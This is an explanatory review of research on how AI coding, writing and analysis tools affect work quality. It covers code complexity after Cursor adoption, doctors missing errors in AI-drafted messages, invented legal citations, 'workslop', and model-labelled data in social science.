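### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can search a project, change many files and run tests. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, estimated what happened to open-source projects that began using it. (This is separate from the study of the company with the doubling target.)

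Cursor users can store a file of instructions for the assistant alongside their code. The researchers searched GitHub for these files and used the date of each repository's first file as its date of adoption. They found 806 suitable repositories, half of which had three or fewer contributors. They selected 1,380 similar repositories that never adopted Cursor, matching on programming language and several months of earlier activity. The monthly data ran from January 2024 to August 2025.

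The increase in speed was large but short. In the first month, lines added rose three- to fivefold and commits rose by 55%. In the second month commits were still up by 14.5%, but after that neither measure showed a significant gain. Warnings and complexity also rose and stayed high for the six months the researchers tracked.

They estimated the average effects with three versions of staggered difference-in-differences. The main version uses projects without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, then subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome. The second, two-way fixed effects, is an older method that can be biased when projects adopt at different times. The third, the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and averages the results.

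| Outcome | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Commits | +2.6%, not significant | +17.8% | −0.7%, not significant |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5%, not significant |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8%, not significant |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant | +1.6%, not significant | −0.3%, not significant |

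All three methods show that developers added more lines, but their results on quality differ. He and colleagues suggest that the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimates are noisier because many of the monthly groups contained fewer than 100 projects. But noise alone does not easily explain the gap, because the plausible ranges for the change in complexity do not overlap. Based on the published margins of error, the range is about −23% to +20% with that method and +27% to +57% with the main one.

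A difference in what the two methods adjust for may matter more. The main method adjusts for each project's size and activity in every month, including those after adoption, while the Callaway and Sant'Anna method uses only conditions before adoption. Adjusting for later changes can remove outside influences, but it can also distort the result if Cursor itself caused those changes. The researchers say they cannot settle the disagreement and advise caution about the quality results. They also report the rise in complexity as about 25% in their discussion but 41.6% in their main table, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figure.

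Several checks suggest the increase is real. The effects on warnings and complexity were stronger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's instructions also made at least 80% of the commits. The pattern held for Python, Go and JavaScript projects. But these checks used the main method, so they would share any bias in it.

Most of the extra warnings were probably not about malfunctions. In a sample from the adopting projects, naming warnings rose from about 12 to 33 per project per month, and warnings about needless complexity rose from about 8 to 23. Warnings about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7. The sample had no comparison group, but it suggests that the main risk was code that is tiresome to read.

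### Could complexity explain why the speed gain faded?

He and colleagues used another statistical model to study the order of events. It predicts each month's result partly from the previous month's result, and uses older values to help separate cause from effect.

After accounting for the growth of each project, the researchers found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings. Much of the rise in warnings therefore seems to come from having more code, and a team that wrote as much code by hand might have had a similar rise. But complexity was still about 9% higher with Cursor, which they take as strong evidence that the code was inherently more complex. This figure is not directly comparable with 41.6%, because the model also accounts for the previous month's complexity.

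Projects with more warnings or complexity added fewer lines in the following month. The researchers write that doubling complexity reduces the lines added by 64.5% and doubling warnings reduces them by 50.3%. If the model uses logarithms, as their main analysis does, the coefficients in their results table imply smaller reductions of about 39% and 33%. With the smaller estimate for complexity, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the next month's added lines by about 22%.

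That slows projects noticeably, but not enough to cancel the gain. The researchers estimate that cancelling Cursor's benefit would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. They also think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into its limits and used it less. Projects still showed a speed gain in months when somebody edited the Cursor instructions file, but those may have been busy months anyway, since editing the file is a sign of activity.

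Lines added is also a throughput metric, so it can miss improvements in quality. A developer who spends a week turning 500 tangled lines into 200 clear ones adds little code but makes the next change easier. The model's finding that complex projects grew more slowly afterwards is therefore weaker evidence of harder maintenance than a record of developers taking longer over comparable tasks.

The same research group later studied agents that open their own pull requests. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) divided projects by whether they already showed signs of using an AI code editor. In the 401 projects with no such signs, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77% after they adopted agents. In the 117 projects with such signs, neither changed significantly on average. Yet complexity rose in both groups, by 35% in the first and 43% in the second.

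Projects in the second group became more complex without producing more code, which would be troubling if agents caused it. But their complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so part of the rise may come from the AI editor, or from whatever led these projects to try agents. Agarwal and colleagues describe such early differences as a limitation of their design. The group was also small, with only 73 comparison projects.

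### Do AI-written problems stay in the code?

Project totals don't show who wrote the problematic code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* examined 302,579 commits that carried an AI tool's label, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. The study ran scanning tools on the code just before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and those commits averaged more than 17 problems each. Because the problems were concentrated in a small share of the commits, a team that scanned every commit could focus on the worst ones. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change, such as unused variables. Many of them were code that catches every possible error and continues running, which can hide the cause of a later failure.

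AI commits also removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, 439,817 against 432,748. Agents thus seem able to do about as much simple tidying as they make necessary. However, they introduced more correctness and security problems than they removed. The number of fixes may be overstated, because the researchers counted a new problem only if it was on a line the commit had changed, but counted an old problem as fixed whenever it disappeared. Rewriting an untidy function for some other reason would count as fixing it.

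This is consistent with the rise in complexity that the Cursor study reports. An agent can delete ten unused variables and add three nested conditions in the same commit, which leaves fewer code smells but makes the program harder to follow.

Of the problems that the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share hardly depended on age.

| Time since the AI commit | Problems still present |
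|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If developers removed problems at a steady rate, the oldest group should have had the fewest left. The flat pattern suggests that problems tend to either disappear early or last a long time, although the groups may also differ in tools and projects. In one serious case, which lasted 42 days, Devin had added a call to the web-scraping tool Firecrawl that used an undefined variable, so that part of the program would crash whenever it ran.

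The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026, but it would grow with the number of AI commits even if their quality improved, so it is weak evidence about the quality of any one commit. The study also doesn't compare AI code with human code. The researchers judged that they could not build a reliable comparison because developers often use AI without labeling it, and they cite earlier work in which code smells in human-written code also lasted a long time. The 22.7% survival rate could therefore be better or worse than the human rate. The researchers manually checked 99 reported problems and found that about 86% were real.

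### How soon do developers rewrite agents' code?

New code that needs rewriting within days is already creating maintenance work. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) compared five coding agents with people, using pull requests from June to August 2025. They took 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each agent and for people, then rechecked the code after three days, one week and three weeks.

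After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line unchanged. The share was lower for all five agents at all three time points. Agents' commits also had more churn and slightly more deletion. Most of the churn happened within the first few days.

The differences in survival were small but consistently in favor of human commits. In random pairs of one human and one agent commit, the human commit survived better more often than the agent commit did, by 5 to 14 percentage points depending on the agent and the interval.

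Size could explain some of this, because a commit counts as fully intact only if every line survives. A typical pull request from Claude Code changed 376 lines, compared with about 60 for a person. If each line independently had a 0.5% chance of changing within three days, a 60-line commit would stay intact 74% of the time and a 376-line commit only 15% of the time, even though the lines were equally good. Real lines tend to change together, which would narrow the gap. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's Codex made changes about as large as people's and its code still survived less often.

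Popescu and colleagues generally followed the first version of the code in each pull request, before review, so some of the early churn may be corrections that a reviewer asked for. That would mean review was working. Agents also worked more often in projects with no followers on GitHub, where plans may change from day to day, although the researchers sampled across levels of popularity to reduce this problem. Rahman's team found with Devin that apparent differences in code survival can disappear when the analysis accounts for many lines changing at once.

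GitClear, which sells code analytics, made a stronger claim in its report *Coding on Copilot: 2023 Data Suggests Downward Pressure on Code Quality*. The report had no control group, so it cannot separate AI's effect from other changes in those years. He et al. cite it as an example of a simplistic account, since much of the technical debt in their own data came with faster growth.

### An experiment that timed later developers

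The strongest evidence that AI help does not make code harder to maintain comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Developers in the study worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes, with about 2,500 lines of deliberately untidy code. The first phase produced 76 valid solutions that added a feature to the application's search, 39 written with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new participants, who could not use AI, each received one of those solutions at random and extended the search further to take account of cost.

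Random assignment is a major advantage over the repository studies because a project's rapid growth could not influence who worked on AI-assisted code. The researchers also measured maintenance directly.

| Result of the second phase | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
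| Lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Own rating of productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A second analysis suggested that code habitual AI users wrote with AI ended up with a slightly higher quality score, by about 0.1 points. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that computed this score, but a company that helps customers find bad code has no obvious interest in reporting that AI does little harm.

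However, the experiment could have missed a moderate penalty. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The plausible range for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is about 22% of the 173-minute median.

The times were also imprecise. About half of the participants took breaks, and the researchers replaced many of their recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Many participants spent hours setting up the software or relearning Java, which they would have had to do no matter who wrote the code. If this preparation took up half of someone's time, code that took 20% longer to change would lengthen the whole task by only 10%.

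A maintenance slowdown too small for this experiment to detect could still matter. In the first phase, AI users finished about 31% faster, though they had chosen to use AI. Suppose a feature takes 10 hours to write by hand and 7 with AI, and other developers later spend 20 hours changing it. If the AI-assisted version takes 15% longer to change, that adds 3 hours and cancels the saving. If the later changes take only 5 hours, the same slowdown adds 45 minutes, and AI still saves 2 hours 15 minutes overall.

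### Why the experiment and the repositories may differ

The two kinds of study looked at very different work.

| | Borg and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Two small features in one application | Whatever 806 projects needed |
| Time span | Two tasks, mostly of a few hours | 20 months of records |
| Tools | Mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor in late 2024 | Cursor, with its agent as the default from February 2025 |
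| Later developers | New to the code, without AI | Mostly the project's own, with or without AI |
| Main evidence | Time and quality of the next change | Complexity, warnings and lines added |

The most important difference between the experiment and the Cursor projects may be the amount of code. Everyone in the experiment had to add the same feature, and the typical AI user added 123 lines, against 166 for the typical person without AI. Developers in the Cursor projects could add as much as they liked, and at first they added several times more. AI-assisted code could therefore be as easy to change, line for line, while an AI-assisted project becomes harder to maintain because it contains much more code.

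Debt may also take several changes to build up. People who extended AI-assisted code were more likely to make already complex code more complex, doing so in 55% of their solutions, compared with 31% of the others. On manual inspection, the cause was usually an extra condition in the search function. People extending AI-assisted code were also more likely to remove such complexity altogether (20% compared with 9%). The experiment covered only one task, and neither tendency had much effect on it. Over twenty tasks, the outcome would depend on whether people removed complexity as fast as they added it.

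The participants were probably careful, too. Most were professional developers, they had volunteered, and their solutions had to pass acceptance tests. Many treated the AI as an assistant that needed watching, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. In *SWE-chat*, security alerts were far more frequent when people barely supervised the agent. Maintainability may also suffer when supervision is light, in which case less careful AI use would produce worse results than the experiment found.

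It is also possible that the experiment is right and the proxies overstate the problem. SonarQube's score was designed for human-written code, and He and colleagues say it is unclear whether it rates AI-written code fairly. AI might write a long function whose many conditions follow a regular pattern, so a person can skim it quickly despite its high score. To test this, researchers could take projects from the Cursor study, pair each with a similar project that never adopted Cursor, and time new developers making comparable changes in both.

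### What if agents do the maintenance?

Whether complex code is hard to maintain depends on who has to read it. If an agent can find and update all six copies of a discount rule in a minute, the duplication hardly matters, though the same change would take a person an afternoon. The best coding style may also depend on the reader. Borg and colleagues noticed that AI users added comments more often, and suggest that these comments may help an AI make later changes but be of little use to human readers.

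The number of code smells that AI commits remove is the best sign so far that agents could make code easier to maintain. Much of this tidying is dull work that people tend to put off, and an agent can do it after every change. But Sun and colleagues found that agents also copy security flaws from nearby code. If they copy tangled designs too, each change could make the next one harder for both agents and people.

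Companies also pay for each attempt an agent makes at maintenance, and a larger, more tangled project gives the agent more to read and more ways to fail. When the agent cannot solve a problem, a person has to take over code that perhaps nobody on the team has read closely. The hardest repairs, such as those during an outage, could therefore become slower even if the average cost of a change falls.

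Single-task tests cannot show whether AI-assisted code becomes harder to maintain, because technical debt appears only over a series of changes. Popescu and colleagues describe MaintainBench, a benchmark that repeatedly changes the requirements to test whether agents' code stays maintainable. A more demanding version would give two groups of agents the same twenty requests in copies of a real project, and tell only one group to simplify the code after each request. Researchers could record failures and computing use at every step, then ask people to make the twenty-first change by hand. If the copies that were not simplified took agents no more effort but took people twice as long, the extra work would depend on how often a person still has to step in.

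## What errors enter AI-assisted writing?

A software team can run its program to see whether it works, but somebody has to check a memo against the facts. The count of finished documents doesn't show whether anyone did. In most experiments so far, experts gave higher ratings to AI drafts that a person had checked than to documents people wrote without AI. But the checkers missed some kinds of error most of the time.

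### An early experiment and its graders

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment run in January and February 2023. In it, 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. They took about 11 minutes less than the others, who needed 27 on average. This was a 40% cut in writing time, and quality rose by 18%.

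Three experienced people in the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7, without knowing which group the writer was in. They could judge whether a press release was clear, persuasive and suited to its purpose, but they could tell much less about its accuracy because the tasks did not require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang explain that requiring accuracy could have made the tasks artificial, or that checking every claim could "overwhelm our budget for evaluators".

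A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they submitted its first answer unchanged, and those who edited its text spent only about three minutes doing so on average. Editing made little difference to the grades, even when people spent longer on it. Noy and Zhang found that most of the edits were superficial, which may explain this, but the graders would also have missed many useful corrections. Someone who spent five minutes replacing a wrong sales figure would probably have received the same grade as someone who left it in.

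The experiment is good evidence that AI helps people write short, generic texts, especially weaker writers, whose grades rose most. It provides little evidence about documents that depend on local facts. When Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again two weeks later, most of those who had found ChatGPT useless in their own jobs said it lacked knowledge of such facts, for example about their customers or products.

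### How fluent text hides errors

A language model can describe a court case that never happened as fluently as a real one, so readers cannot find such errors from the text alone.

| Error | Example | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A hospital note spells out an abbreviation wrongly | The original record |
| Invented source | A legal brief cites a decision that does not exist | A search for the decision |
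| Missing substance | A reply to a patient omits the most important question | Knowledge of what a good reply would contain |

A kind tone can also mislead readers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that higher ratings for empathy sometimes went with less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

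Missing substance can be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise something that is absent, as *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the drug might require some adjustment in diet. The draft may have contained no false statement, but it did not raise the possibility of pregnancy. Her doctor deleted the suggestion and asked whether she could be pregnant.

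*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study of 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies sentence by sentence. On one set of 300 messages, three small models with minimal instructions produced only 26% of the content in the clinicians' replies. Only 7% of what the models wrote matched anything in those replies, so a clinician would have had to delete most of it. The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information.

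These percentages are not error rates, since two good doctors can write quite different replies to the same patient. The three models were also much smaller than the best ones available. According to Dartmouth, adapting the models to the way clinicians write reduced the editing needed by 26%. The study estimated the editing by comparing texts, not by timing doctors, so it cannot show whether the drafts would save time.

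### Errors that doctors leave in

Doctors are supposed to correct a draft before it reaches the patient. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well they do this, in a simulation that Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a mistake in the name of a medicine
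- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, only five noticed the one involving a child, and one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

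Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. At least 65% left each error in, so at least 20% edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that records how often doctors edit drafts would count those edited messages as checked.

The simulation has no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, so it cannot show that AI made the replies worse. An overworked doctor might have missed the child's symptoms even without a draft. The researchers chose to include four flawed drafts in 18, so that share doesn't measure how often drafts contain serious errors in practice.

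Estimates of how often AI-drafted messages to patients contain harmful errors vary with the patients and the model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In one, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for 100 hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death if nobody edited them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis, was more reassuring. The studies it covered generally found no major harmful errors, though they did find occasional inaccuracies.

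Doctors may also rely on drafts less in real clinics than in a simulation. In three early hospital trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one of these trials, they sent 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians rarely used the drafts and almost always had to edit them, and that time savings were inconsistent. Most of this evidence comes from older models, and staff may edit less as drafts improve.

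*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial from October 2026 with real patients in a children's emergency department. Researchers compared 58 AI-drafted discharge documents with 59 that staff assembled from a standard template. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
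| Abbreviation spelt out wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Doctors therefore left 20 of these 44 errors in the final documents, despite editing most of the drafts. Reviewers judged none of the remaining errors to be serious, and families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. But with only 58 AI-assisted documents, the trial cannot rule out serious errors in up to about 5% of such documents. It was also limited to one hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

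### When checked drafts are better

Several studies compared documents that doctors wrote alone with AI drafts that doctors had reviewed. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft, and a third told the AI what to change. Other surgeons from the group then rated the answers without knowing how they were written.

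Raters judged both kinds of AI-assisted answer to be more accurate, more complete and safer than the answers surgeons wrote from scratch. They considered 14 of the answers from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts and 5 of those that surgeons had revised through instructions. But the surgeons had changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly, so much of the advantage probably came from the drafts themselves. The answers from scratch also averaged only about 90 characters, roughly a quarter of the length of the others, so the difference in ratings may reflect how little busy surgeons write as much as how well they edit.

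Some corrections mattered, as when a surgeon fixed a draft that assured patients no needle would go into the eye, although some steps of the operation do use needles. Another surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". The AI's default replaced his own judgement, although a hospital might welcome more uniform advice.

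*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. Experts generally preferred AI drafts that doctors had edited to documents that doctors wrote alone, and they rated the same drafts lowest before editing. The AI was a small, fast model, so a stronger one might have needed less correction. The hospital department had helped develop the tool, but the experts did not know how each document was made.

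The Kyoto doctors saved little or no time with AI. They spent about a minute less on each summary but nearly a minute more on each referral, and either difference could be chance. The tool improved most aspects of quality, but a hospital that counted documents per hour would have seen no clear benefit. When such counts hide a change in quality, it is usually a loss.

Larger comparisons also favour AI. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports a study of emergency discharge notes at a South Korean hospital. Notes that doctors wrote with AI help scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and 4.23 for completeness, while notes they wrote themselves scored 4.20 and 4.03. But the unedited AI drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the doctors may have deleted some useful details.

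Imperial College London describes a comparison of AI-generated and clinician-written summaries, based on 1,294 real hospital stays. Twelve doctors who did not know how each summary had been produced approved 92% of the AI-generated summaries and 70% of the clinician-written ones with only minor changes. But an approval rate can reflect only the errors that doctors notice, and most doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues let serious errors through.

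### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the decisions and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case is one of the earliest in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin.

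The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Jones (2025), in a mailing list message titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, gave the total as 212 on 16 July 2025. It had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

As with the catalogued security flaws in software, a growing total does not show that the average filing has become worse, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for false citations. But the database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

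The database also covers people with very different training. Of its 1,492 US cases, 885 involve people representing themselves, who may have been unable to afford legal help. The 587 that involve lawyers are more relevant to whether law firms have become less careful. Vaquill counted 4 of these in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Penalties give lawyers more reason to check their work than most writers have, but some lawyers still don't look up every citation. Vaquill found a recorded professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. Where the database gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000. Banning general chatbots would not solve the problem, because some of the cases involve research tools sold specifically to lawyers.

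An invented decision is also one of the easier errors to prove, because a search will show that it does not exist. Someone has to read a real decision to discover that it does not support the lawyer's argument. The database records seven misrepresented cases in the *Mata* filing besides the invented ones. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a court in Oregon objected when fake citations were removed from a filing but the statements of law they had supported stayed in, leaving the argument without support.

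### What workslop costs its readers

Opponents rarely search office documents for mistakes, and a colleague often has to deal with the problems a poor one causes. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports on researchers who surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. They call AI-generated memos, reports and emails "workslop" when they look polished but lack substance.

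About 40% of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month. On average, respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. They reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each instance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

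AB magazine, an accountancy publication, explains that AI accounts for only about 20 minutes of those two hours. Employees would have spent the rest on the document even if the sender had not used AI. If the cost is proportional to the time, AI accounts for about a sixth of it, or $1.5 million of the $9 million. The $186 seems to apply only to the 40% of employees who received workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 would give more than $22 million a year.

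The survey came from Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a coaching company with an interest in the result. In its summary of the findings, BetterUp calls the problem a failure of leadership and advertises a platform that it says will turn AI spending into better performance. This does not make the answers false, but they are estimates by recipients, who often cannot know whether a colleague used AI. People may call a bad memo workslop because they suspect AI wrote it, and forget that they received equally bad memos before AI writing tools were common.

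The extra 20 minutes can still matter when a document has many readers. Suppose AI saves the writer 11 minutes, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and 15.4% of the resulting documents take every reader an extra 20 minutes. The average loss is then about 3 minutes per reader, so an organisation would lose time overall on a document with four or more readers. These numbers come from different people doing different work, so the break-even point is only an illustration. But the writer's count of finished documents would rise even when the organisation lost time, and it would not include the time readers lost.

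### Polished papers with weaker research

Scientific papers allow a larger test of whether good prose still indicates good work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from three online archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that researchers post before or without formal peer review.

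To identify AI use, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those in older, human-written abstracts and in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They then measured how authors' output changed after their first apparently AI-assisted paper and compared it with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. Adopters' output rose by 36% in the archive that covers physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% in biology and by 60% in the social sciences.

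AI may not have caused all of this increase. Authors who write more papers give the detector more chances to flag one, and those who were about to become more productive may have been more eager to try AI. Kusumegi and colleagues say their results do not establish cause and effect.

Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose (measured by the length of sentences and words) were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to have been published. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

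An editor who knew which papers were AI-assisted could treat complex writing in them as a mild warning. But editors usually don't know, and across all papers the two relationships partly cancel out. The detector also almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text, so the reversal may apply mainly to people who accept AI prose with few changes. The study's data end before much more capable models arrived.

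The reversal compares AI-assisted papers with one another, so it does not show that the average paper has become worse. The amount of good research could grow even if the share of publishable papers fell. Suppose a group of scientists used to write 100 papers a year, of which 50 passed peer review, and now writes 150, of which 60 pass. The share has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the group produces ten more sound papers a year. Someone who counted only manuscripts would see just the 50% increase in output.

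Polished English was never a fair test of research, either. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output rose by 43% to 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. AI probably helps many researchers describe good work that they once struggled to write up in a second language. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if editors can no longer judge by the prose and have no time to check the methods, they may rely more on the reputation of the author or university, which would put many of the same researchers at a disadvantage again.

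## What errors enter AI-assisted analysis and research?

Readers of an analysis usually see a chart and a conclusion, but not the many small decisions that turned raw data into them. If one of those decisions was wrong, the chart may look just as convincing, and the analysis still counts as finished.

### How a finished analysis can be wrong

Suppose the online shop asks 1,000 customers to rate it from 1 to 5. The 900 who reply give it an average of 4.0, and the data file records the other 100 as zeros. If an AI-written program treats those zeros as ratings, the average drops to 3.6. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) lists the treatment of missing values among the unstated choices that stop other researchers from reproducing a result.

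The program may also misread a variable. If a column named "active" marks everyone who has an account, but the analyst needs the customers who bought something recently, code that uses the column would still run without any warning.

Trying many versions of an analysis is a less obvious risk. If discount codes have no effect on spending, one statistical test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. An analyst who tries 20 independent versions of the test has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Writing 20 versions by hand is tedious enough to discourage most people, but an agent can do it in minutes. The analyst may then report the version that found an effect, without meaning to deceive anyone.

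Even correct figures can lead to a false conclusion. Customers who use discount codes may spend more because frequent shoppers are more likely to look for codes. In that case, the figures would not support the conclusion that the codes raised spending.

Analysts made all these mistakes before AI, so the question is whether AI makes them more common. In a 2023 experiment, researchers randomly gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of much higher quality. On a managerial problem that the researchers expected to be beyond the model, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

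A firm that counted only finished tasks could not have told these two results apart. But the researchers chose the second task because the model was bad at it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such tasks come up in ordinary consulting. Current models are also far better than GPT-4, but it is probably still hard to know in advance which tasks a model will get wrong, even if this particular weakness is gone.

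### Finding errors in published research

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people check other people's analyses. In 2024 they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the results (run the original code and get the numbers in the article), look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings.

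Some teams could not use AI, and some could use ChatGPT however they liked. In a third group, the AI-led teams, ChatGPT had to do the work, and the researchers could not read the article, the data or the code themselves.

| | People only | People with AI | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
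| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

Counting reproduced studies would have shown almost no difference between the first two groups, but the teams with AI found fewer than half as many major errors. These are faults that could in theory change a study's estimates, such as a wrongly merged dataset. In later discussion groups, members of these teams said AI had sped up their work, although the recorded times show no gain.

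The loss is less certain than the averages suggest, because results varied greatly from team to team. The 33 teams without AI found about 56 major errors in total, and the 35 teams with AI found about 26. Teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata did much better than every other group, so they account for a good part of the difference. Teams with AI also missed a larger share of the errors the organisers already knew about, but the difference was about 4 percentage points and could easily be chance. Across all three groups, teams missed about 85% of these known errors on average.

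The AI-led result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. As the title of *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) indicates, agents have since reached the top of the scoring range on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations. But reproducing a result is much easier than finding its errors. If the original code merges two tables wrongly, rerunning it will give the same wrong number, and the study will count as successfully reproduced.

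### When a model labels the data

AI can also introduce errors before the statistical analysis begins. Social scientists often sort thousands of texts into categories, for example by whether a sentence from a party manifesto takes a right-wing position on the economy. Many now use language models for this.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how this affects the conclusions. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks for which human labels already existed. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted an error if the two tests gave different results on whether a difference was statistically significant, or on its direction.

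When run on GPT-4o's labels, the tests found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, the tests missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall error rate, with the two kinds of case weighted equally, was 31%. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% random labels would give.

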